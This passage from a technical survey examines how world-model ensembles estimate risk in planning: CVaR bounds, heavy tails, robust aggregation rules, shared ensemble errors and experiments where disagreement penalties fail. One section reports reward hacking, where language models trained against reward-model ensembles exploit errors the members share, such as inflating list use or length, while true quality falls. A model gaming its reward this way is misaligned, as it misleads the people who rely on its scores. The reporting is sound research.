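The agents earned less reward with the guarantee. A method that constrained CVaR earned 123 on the battery task, compared with 81 for the Cantelli method, and also earned more on the other two tasks. But the CVaR method kept the chance of exceeding the limit within 2% in 0%, 87% and 53% of training runs on the three tasks, compared with 100%, 87% and 87% for the Cantelli method.

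### The worst-case CVaR is a lower confidence bound

Dropping the normal assumption also changes CVaR. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of a normal distribution lies 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. For an arbitrary distribution it can lie up to 3 below. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the general formula for a known mean and standard deviation:

lowest possible CVaR = mean − √((1 − α)/α) × standard deviation.

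This follows from the variance alone. Suppose the worst fraction α of outcomes averages d below the mean. The rest must then average αd/(1 − α) above it. The variance is smallest when the outcomes within each group are equal, in which case it is αd²/(1 − α). Solving for d gives the formula. Setting α = 1/N gives √(N − 1), the limit on how many spreads one member can lie from the mean.

The result justifies the LCB without assuming a normal distribution. An LCB equals the worst-case CVaR at α = 1/(1 + κ²), so κ = 1 corresponds to α = 0.5, κ = 2 to α = 0.2, and EfficientTDMPC's κ of about 3.5 to an α of about 0.075. The LCB penalises high outliers because you can't tell from a mean and a standard deviation whether the unusual outcomes are good or bad, and in the worst case they are bad.

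*Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) works out how much some knowledge of the distribution's shape would help. These are the largest possible distances of CVaR below the mean, in standard deviations:

| Known shape | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution | 3.00 | 9.95 |
| Symmetric | 2.24 | 7.07 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 2.11 | 6.67 |
| Normal | 1.75 | 2.67 |

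At α = 0.1, assuming symmetry removes most of the gap between an arbitrary distribution and a normal one. At α = 0.01, even a symmetric distribution with one peak can be two and a half times as bad as the normal. Symmetry is also doubtful when one outcome is a crash, because few tasks offer an equally large and equally likely gain.

All these limits require the true mean and standard deviation, but five members give only rough estimates of both. If the tails are heavy and no member's prediction falls in them, the estimated standard deviation can be far too small.

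### How extremes grow with the ensemble

Adding members makes the worst-member rule harsher, and heavy tails speed this up. A standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution. With a tail index of 2 and a minimum of 1, the chance of a loss larger than x is 1/x², and the average loss is 2. The table gives the expected largest and second-largest loss among N members, with the largest of N standard normal draws for comparison:

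| Members | Normal: largest | Pareto: largest | Pareto: second-largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.06 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.68 | 2.84 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 12.56 | 6.28 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.75 | 8.87 |

Going from five members to 50 nearly doubles the worst-member penalty under the normal distribution. Under the Pareto distribution, the gap between the worst loss and the average grows about fivefold, from 2.06 to 10.56. The second-largest loss grows at the same rate as the largest, so using the second-worst member instead lowers the penalty but doesn't stop its growth. CVaR is much more stable. At α = 0.4, the expected average of the two largest of five losses is 3.05, close to the distribution's true CVaR of 3.16.

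This Pareto distribution has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so the spread never settles down as the ensemble grows. The rules differ in what they need:

| Rule | What must be finite | Effect of adding members |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average return | Score settles |
| LCB and variance penalty | Variance | Score settles, but slowly if the average fourth power is infinite |
| Worst member | Average loss, for the expected score to exist | Score keeps falling if losses have no limit |
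| CVaR | Average loss in the tail | Score settles |
| Median, or a k-th worst rule with k/N fixed | Nothing | Score settles |

The fourth power matters because a variance is an average of squared deviations, and the accuracy of an average depends on the variance of the values averaged.

### Estimating CVaR from heavy-tailed samples

CVaR can be hard to estimate even when it exists. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) proves how fast the estimate improves with n independent samples. If the probability of a large loss falls exponentially with its size, the usual estimator's chance of an error of at least ε, for small ε, shrinks exponentially with nα²ε². Halving the error then takes about four times as many samples.

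For heavier tails, they assume only that the average of |loss|^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2, and they use an estimator that discards very large losses. The probability of an error larger than ε is then at most

8 × exp(−c × n × (αε)^(p/(p−1))),

where c depends on the distribution. At p = 2, halving the error still takes four times as many samples. It takes eight times as many at p = 1.5 and 64 times as many at p = 1.2. Halving α has the same effect as halving ε, so estimates deep in a heavy tail need very large samples.

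The estimator is unsuitable for five members and makes more sense for hundreds of particles. Its cut-off rises with each sample, so it can discard a loss that comes first but keep the same loss if it comes hundredth. For the Pareto example with p = 1.5 and a chosen error probability of 5%, the cut-off is 1.2 for the first sample, 3.5 for the fifth and 26 for the hundredth. The worst tenth of losses starts at 3.16, which is above the cut-offs for the first four members, so those members couldn't contribute to CVaR at α = 0.1.

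Tangri and Calliess make a related argument for preferring an LCB when α is small. The variance of a CVaR estimate, relative to the quantity being estimated, grows in proportion to 1/(αn), because only the worst fraction α of the samples contributes. An estimate built from the mean and variance uses every sample and doesn't deteriorate this way, as long as most episodes have some cost. But their proof also requires a limit on how variable the squared costs are, and heavy tails can violate that condition.

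Planning guarantees often avoid the problem by assuming a maximum cost. Pariente and Indelman's error bounds for nested CVaR are proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest possible step costs. If ordinary steps have costs between 0 and 10 but a rare accident has a cost of 10,000, the bounds become a thousand times looser.

### Rules that resist outliers

A planner can limit the influence of an extreme prediction by using the second-worst member's prediction, taking the median, or trimming the highest and lowest predictions before averaging. All three rules give plan C a score of 16 and select it, because they remove member 5's prediction of zero. That is the right choice if member 5 has diverged, but if it is the only member that has learned about a real hazard, removing its prediction leaves the planner with no warning of that hazard.

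The loss is even clearer when the environment itself is heavy-tailed. Suppose a plan returns 10 in 99% of runs and loses 2,000 in the other 1%, for a true average of −10.1. All five members model this perfectly, and each runs 20 particles. A given member has an 82% chance of sampling no losses, which makes its average 10. If it samples one loss, its average is −90.5. Often four members will average 10 and one about −90, which looks just like a diverging member. The second-worst rule scores the plan at 10 in 77% of cases, and the median does so in 95%, so both usually rank it above a safe plan that returns 9.

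A standard way to estimate an average from heavy-tailed data is the median of means, which splits the samples into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* notes that such estimators keep an error of order 1/√n where the ordinary average loses its guarantees. If the five members agree, taking the median of their averages is this method with five groups. Its failure here is consistent with the theory. The plan's returns have a standard deviation of 200, so an error of 20 is normal for 100 particles, and that is enough to make a bad plan look good.

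Truncating the losses before calculating CVaR causes a similar bias. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) considers an estimator that counts any loss above a cut-off b as zero. If b lies beyond the quantile where the tail begins, CVaR comes out too low by at most

M/(α × b^(p−1)),

where M is an upper limit on the average of |loss|^p. In the Pareto example at α = 0.1, a cut-off of 20 lowers the estimated loss from 6.32 to 5.32, although only one loss in 400 exceeds 20. Raising the cut-off to 100 reduces the bias to 0.2, but lets more of the extreme values back in.

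Clipping is milder, because it limits the size of a bad prediction without removing it. With a floor of −100, a member that predicts −6,000 counts as predicting −100, and the worst-member rule still rejects the plan if another plan scores higher. But a floor that is too high hides part of a real loss. In the example with the rare loss of 2,000, a floor of −100 raises the plan's average from −10.1 to 8.9. The safest limits are the ones the task imposes. If each step's reward must lie between 0 and 1, a 100-step return must lie between 0 and 100, and clipping to that range changes only impossible predictions.

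### Telling a broken member from a correct warning

Information beyond the predicted returns can help show whether a lone low prediction is an error or a correct warning:

- The predicted path. A diverging rollout often passes through impossible positions or speeds, while a rollout that ends in a real crash should look plausible until then.
- The other members' view of the same moment. The planner can start all five members from the state just before the predicted crash. If they all predict a crash from there, they disagree only about whether the plan reaches that state.
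- The member's record. A network with unusually large errors on held-out data deserves less weight, especially if those errors occur in similar situations.
- More particles. If the low average came from bad luck in sampling, the members' averages will move closer together. If the members really disagree, the gap will remain.
- More members. With PETS's resampling, a single recorded crash appears in about three of every five resamples, and in exactly one of five only 6% of the time. If new networks trained on fresh resamples also predict the crash, a training accident becomes a less likely explanation.

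None of these checks is conclusive, and Lu and colleagues found that similarity to the training data is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

The larger the loss a member predicts, the stronger the evidence the planner needs to dismiss it. Suppose plan B reliably returns 12, while plan C returns 16 unless member 5 is right. If member 5 predicts 0 for C, C has the higher expected return as long as the chance that member 5 is right is below 25%. If member 5 predicts −1,000, that chance must be below about 0.4%. But the median and the second-worst rule dismiss a prediction of −1,000 as easily as a prediction of 0.

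## When disagreement misses the danger or flags harmless states

When one member predicts a disaster, the planner at least has a warning to check. All four rules rely on an argument about where such warnings appear:

1. Members disagree where the model is wrong.
2. Where the model is wrong, a plan is likely to turn out worse than predicted.
3. Lowering a plan's score when the members disagree therefore leads the planner to safer plans.

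There is good evidence that the first premise often holds. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on 427 hours of recordings from 210 simulated tasks. They concluded that its failures come from gaps in the data, and developed three signals that predict where it will fail. Lu and colleagues also found rank correlations of up to 0.82 between disagreement and error. But ensemble members can also agree on a wrong prediction.

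### Five members that omit the same hazard

Suppose plan F takes a robot across a yard in winter. All the training data come from summer, so no member has learned about ice. The five members predict returns of 16, 16, 17, 15 and 16, but the robot will slip and get 0.

| Rule | Plan F | Best of plans A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 12.8 (C) |
| LCB (κ = 1) | 15.37 | 9.37 (A) |
| Variance penalty (λ = 0.1) | 15.96 | 11.20 (B) |
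| Worst member | 15 | 9.4 (D) |
| CVaR (α = 0.4) | 15.5 | 9.5 (A) |

Every rule picks F by a wide margin. Changing κ, λ or α makes no difference, because F has the highest mean and the highest minimum, and no other plan has a smaller spread. Adding members trained on the same summer data wouldn't help either.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can and can't measure. They study automated judges that score a language model's answers, but the mathematics applies to any ensemble. Split each member's error into a part c that all N members share and a part u of its own, with all these parts independent. Then

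variance of the error in the mean = Var(c) + Var(u)/N

average squared spread = Var(u) × (N − 1)/N

One ensemble can disagree more than another and still be more accurate, because disagreement does not measure the error that all members share. Suppose five members have a shared error with a standard deviation of 3 and individual errors with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is typically off by 3.03, but their squared spread averages only 0.8. If they instead have no shared error and individual errors with a standard deviation of 3, their mean is typically off by only 1.34, while their squared spread averages 7.2.

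Adding members does little to reduce the errors they share. If half of each member's error variance is shared, averaging five members is as accurate as averaging 1.67 independent ones, and averaging a hundred is as accurate as averaging 1.98.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no formula based only on the members' predictions can detect a shared error. Two worlds can differ in a plan's true return by some amount h and still produce the same predictions, if every member overestimates the return by h more in the world where it is lower. Any score calculated from those predictions is then the same in both worlds, so the planner needs information from outside the ensemble to tell them apart.

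A shared error is harmless if it is the same for every plan, since overestimating them all by 5 doesn't change the ranking. *Wrong Together* (2026) examined shared error in programs that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. The programs shared 58% of their error variance, and 65% of that shared part was constant across countries. Disagreement was better at identifying errors in the differences between estimates than errors in the estimates themselves, probably because constant errors cancel in the subtraction. Estimating each question's bias from real answers in seven countries cut the average error in other countries from 0.194 to 0.129.

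### What ensembles of reward models show

Chatbot developers have tested several of these rules. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then search for answers that it scores highly. Like a planner, the search tends to find the model's errors. In the simplest version, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the average score from five reward models, the lowest score, and the average minus a variance penalty. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, supplying the training labels and grading the chosen answers. The researchers also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

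With flipped labels, as the number of answers per prompt grew to 12,500, the answers selected by the ensemble's average score had rising predicted scores but eventually falling true scores. The worst-member rule and the variance penalty avoided this. All three methods outperformed a single reward model, by about 75% with flipped labels and about 30% without. When the language model was trained with reinforcement learning instead, the two pessimistic rules reduced the problem, but preventing it also required a small penalty for departing from the original model.

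Coste and colleagues say that the worst-member rule depends on at least one member not overestimating the reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, show how this condition can fail. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. They could then compare ensembles whose members came from different pretrained models with ensembles whose members all came from the same one.

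The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining their predictions. On a summarisation task with the largest reward models, averaging over members from different pretrained models produced summaries that beat the original language model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for members from one pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model. The mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation performed similarly, and the minimum was worse overall. The pessimistic rules slightly outperformed the mean only on summarisation with smaller reward models.

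Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five members shared. About 8% of the answers in one preference dataset were lists, but after training, around half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was based on people's preferences, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was based on factual accuracy. Every member rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members disagree about borderline answers but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

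*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) supports the more pessimistic of these two studies. In it, a language model learned to solve mathematics problems using scores from an ensemble of evaluators. The model's accuracy rose and then fell, while the ensemble's score kept rising.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) helps explain why a different rule for combining predictions can't correct an overestimate that all ensemble members share. It treats the rules as versions of one calculation, in which an imaginary adversary shifts probability towards lower rewards. Averaging allows no shift, the worst-member rule allows any shift, and the variance penalty lies between them if rewards follow a normal distribution. Even with no limit on the shift, the adversary can't push the estimate below the lowest reward that any member predicts, which is still too high when every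 member overestimates.

Varying the training data can reduce shared errors. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that ranks lists of items to show users, gives each member different batches of data and scores each list by an LCB. But it can't correct a bias that all the members share, such as one caused by how the data were recorded.

### World models that agree and are wrong

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that predictors can agree more while their predictions get worse. They studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from images. These models compress each image into an internal state and predict the next state. The researchers trained five predictors to measure disagreement and ran 50-step rollouts on four simulated tasks.

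When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, the model tended to drift back towards familiar internal states, whatever the real robot would have done. The disagreement then fell although the predictions were still wrong, so a penalty on disagreement would shrink just as the rollout became unrealistic. If the familiar states had high rewards, the model also overestimated the return. In an ensemble like the one in PETS, which predicts positions and speeds directly, errors and disagreement grew together. The researchers judged the drift by eye from plots, and they call it an observation rather than a definitive finding.

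Disagreement can also miss a danger created by a change in the environment. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. They tested UNISafe, the safety filter from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which overrides an action when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold. The disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car hit an obstacle.

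Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted state with the state inferred from the next camera image. A larger prediction error makes the filter consider a wider range of possible states and use the lowest safety estimate in that range. In the slippery zone the error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time. Afrin and Shihab's proof shows that this kind of outside information is needed. But it arrives only once the car is in the zone, so a planner couldn't use it to choose a route beforehand.

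### When states differ but returns don't

The second premise can fail even if disagreement finds every error. Suppose a robot crosses an empty hall, and its reward depends only on reaching the far side. Five ensemble members predict different arrival points, spaced 1 metre apart from 2 metres left of centre to 2 metres right, but they all predict a return of 12.

The spread of the returns is zero, so a rule applied to returns gives the plan its full 12 points. The spread of the final positions is 1.41 metres. If the planner subtracts 2 points per metre of spread, the plan scores 9.17, and the planner chooses a worse plan that is certain to return 10, even though the difference in final position doesn't affect the return.

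The MOPO proof by Yu and colleagues also uses the error in the predicted state in place of that error's effect on future reward, so its lower bound can be far too low when large state errors have little effect on reward. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts MOPO with MOBILE, a later method that samples possible next states, estimates the value of each and penalises the uncertainty in those values. MOBILE's penalty would be zero in the empty hall.

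Measuring disagreement about returns can instead miss danger, because returns can agree by accident. Suppose there is a wall just beyond the far side of the hall. The members predict that the robot will arrive at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres per second, and the rollout ends on arrival, so they again all predict a return of 12. If the robot can stop in time only from 2 metres per second or less, three of the five predictions lead to a crash just after the rollout ends, a danger that measuring disagreement about speed would have flagged.

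Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that reward predictions can look accurate while state predictions are badly wrong. She compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a published planning agent, on the half-cheetah task. Errors in predicted rewards were small, ranging from 0.03 to 0.09 across the five models. But return fell as errors in predicted quantities such as the robot's speed grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The largest model had nearly the best reward predictions and the worst state predictions, and its return collapsed. The comparison covered five related models on one task, and it measured errors rather than disagreement.

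Measuring the whole state could also miss an error in one part of it if the measure treats all parts equally. In another model that Vakalis tested, the overall change in the internal state after an action pointed in nearly the right direction, but the part of the change that determined the robot's speed pointed in an almost unrelated direction and was about twice as large as it should have been. In a separate test on DreamerV3, disagreement ranked errors well near the training data but less well further away, where it matters most for planning.

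### A penalty that came with more collisions

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, July 2026) tested the argument's conclusion directly. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 10-metre square containing eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Its lidar measured distances in 32 directions, up to 5 metres away. The task was partially observable because the robot couldn't see hidden obstacles or measure how the visible ones were moving.

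At each step, the planner compared 50 action sequences of ten steps each. It scored them by the predicted distance to the goal, a small cost for large actions and a risk term with weight λ. Wang kept the world model and the planner fixed and changed only the risk term:

- Disagreement is the spread of the predicted states. The ensemble version used three members.
- The collision predictor is a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps, each labelled by whether it ended in a collision.
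- Time to collision is the number of predicted steps before the robot comes within 0.4 metres of an obstacle.
- Minimum lidar distance is the shortest distance to any obstacle along the predicted path, assuming that the obstacles stay where the robot last saw them.

These are the percentages of 200 episodes that ended in a collision, using the same starting layouts throughout:

| Weight λ | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Minimum lidar distance |
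|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

Wang argues that this happened because disagreement had almost nothing to do with obstacles. Across about 50,000 states, its correlation with closeness to an obstacle was 0.108. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, which the models could predict fairly well once the robot had seen them. Disagreement was higher in open areas with little data, so Wang argues that the penalty pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps that were predictable but more dangerous.

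The evidence that the penalty failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Wang reports a significance test comparing disagreement with the collision predictor, but none for the rise from 26% to 34%. If we treat the episodes as independent, the 95% interval for that rise runs from about −1 to 17 percentage points. Pairing episodes that share a layout might narrow it. Wang also doesn't say which world model produced these results. An ensemble of three gives a noisy estimate of the spread, which pulls correlations towards zero, though Wang reduced the noise by averaging over 20 actions in each state.

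With λ at zero, the planner's score included no penalty for collisions, so it did not discourage the planner from hitting an obstacle, even when the planner predicted the collision. The three successful risk terms added that penalty. A disagreement term would have had to serve as the collision penalty, whereas pessimism normally adjusts a predicted return that already penalizes failure. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using disagreement as a measure of danger, but it doesn't test pessimism about a return that penalizes collisions.

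Wang also found that better predictions didn't lead to better plans. One model had half the prediction error of another but earned equivalent rewards. A likely reason is that hidden obstacles affect the predictions for all candidate plans similarly, so the errors largely cancel when the planner ranks the plans. Wang limits these claims to partially observable tasks with abrupt costs, such as collisions, and says that disagreement penalties behave more sensibly when the agent can observe everything and the environment changes smoothly.

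### What separates the successes from the failures

Pessimism has also had clear successes. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) used an early version of RWM-U, which Singh later audited, to train a walking robot's controller from recordings of an expert. With λ at 0.5 or below, the controller earned high rewards in the model but often collided with things or couldn't walk when tested. With λ = 1, it walked well. With λ at 2 or above, it stood still or barely moved, showing the excessive caution that Guo and colleagues warned about. Robust imitative planning also succeeded more often when it used the worst member or the average than when it used a single model.

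The same kind of penalty can help on one task and hurt on another. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) tested disagreement penalties of different strengths on four tasks, with 100 random seeds and 50 episodes per run. Some strengths improved success on three of the tasks, but every strength lowered average success on the fourth, TwoRoom. The penalty that Ni and colleagues added to NEUBAY likewise helped on some robot datasets and ruined the results in mazes.

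These settings differ in what counts as failure. The walking robot's reward already fell when its body tilted or its knees touched something, and the main danger was a controller that exploited errors in the model, which penalising disagreement addressed directly. In Wang's task, the robot could hit an obstacle whose position the model had predicted correctly.

It also matters whether unfamiliar states are dangerous. The recordings from Li and colleagues' real robot contained no falls or collisions, so avoiding unfamiliar states helped to avoid these failures. In Wang's task, the least predictable places were often harmless open floor. Cao and Bansal's slippery zone was dangerous even though it looked familiar.

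A pessimistic planner also needs a safe, familiar option to fall back on. The walking robot could stay close to the expert's way of walking. Cao and Bansal also tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the conditions after training, UNISafe had the fewest failures of the methods tested. But it classified so many states as unfamiliar that its safety controller kept taking over, and the arm often stalled before finishing the task.

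Wang suggests checking a risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it, and rejecting it if its correlation with failure is below 0.3. Disagreement would have failed that check here. But the check requires examples of failure, which data as safe as Li and colleagues' real-robot recordings do not contain.
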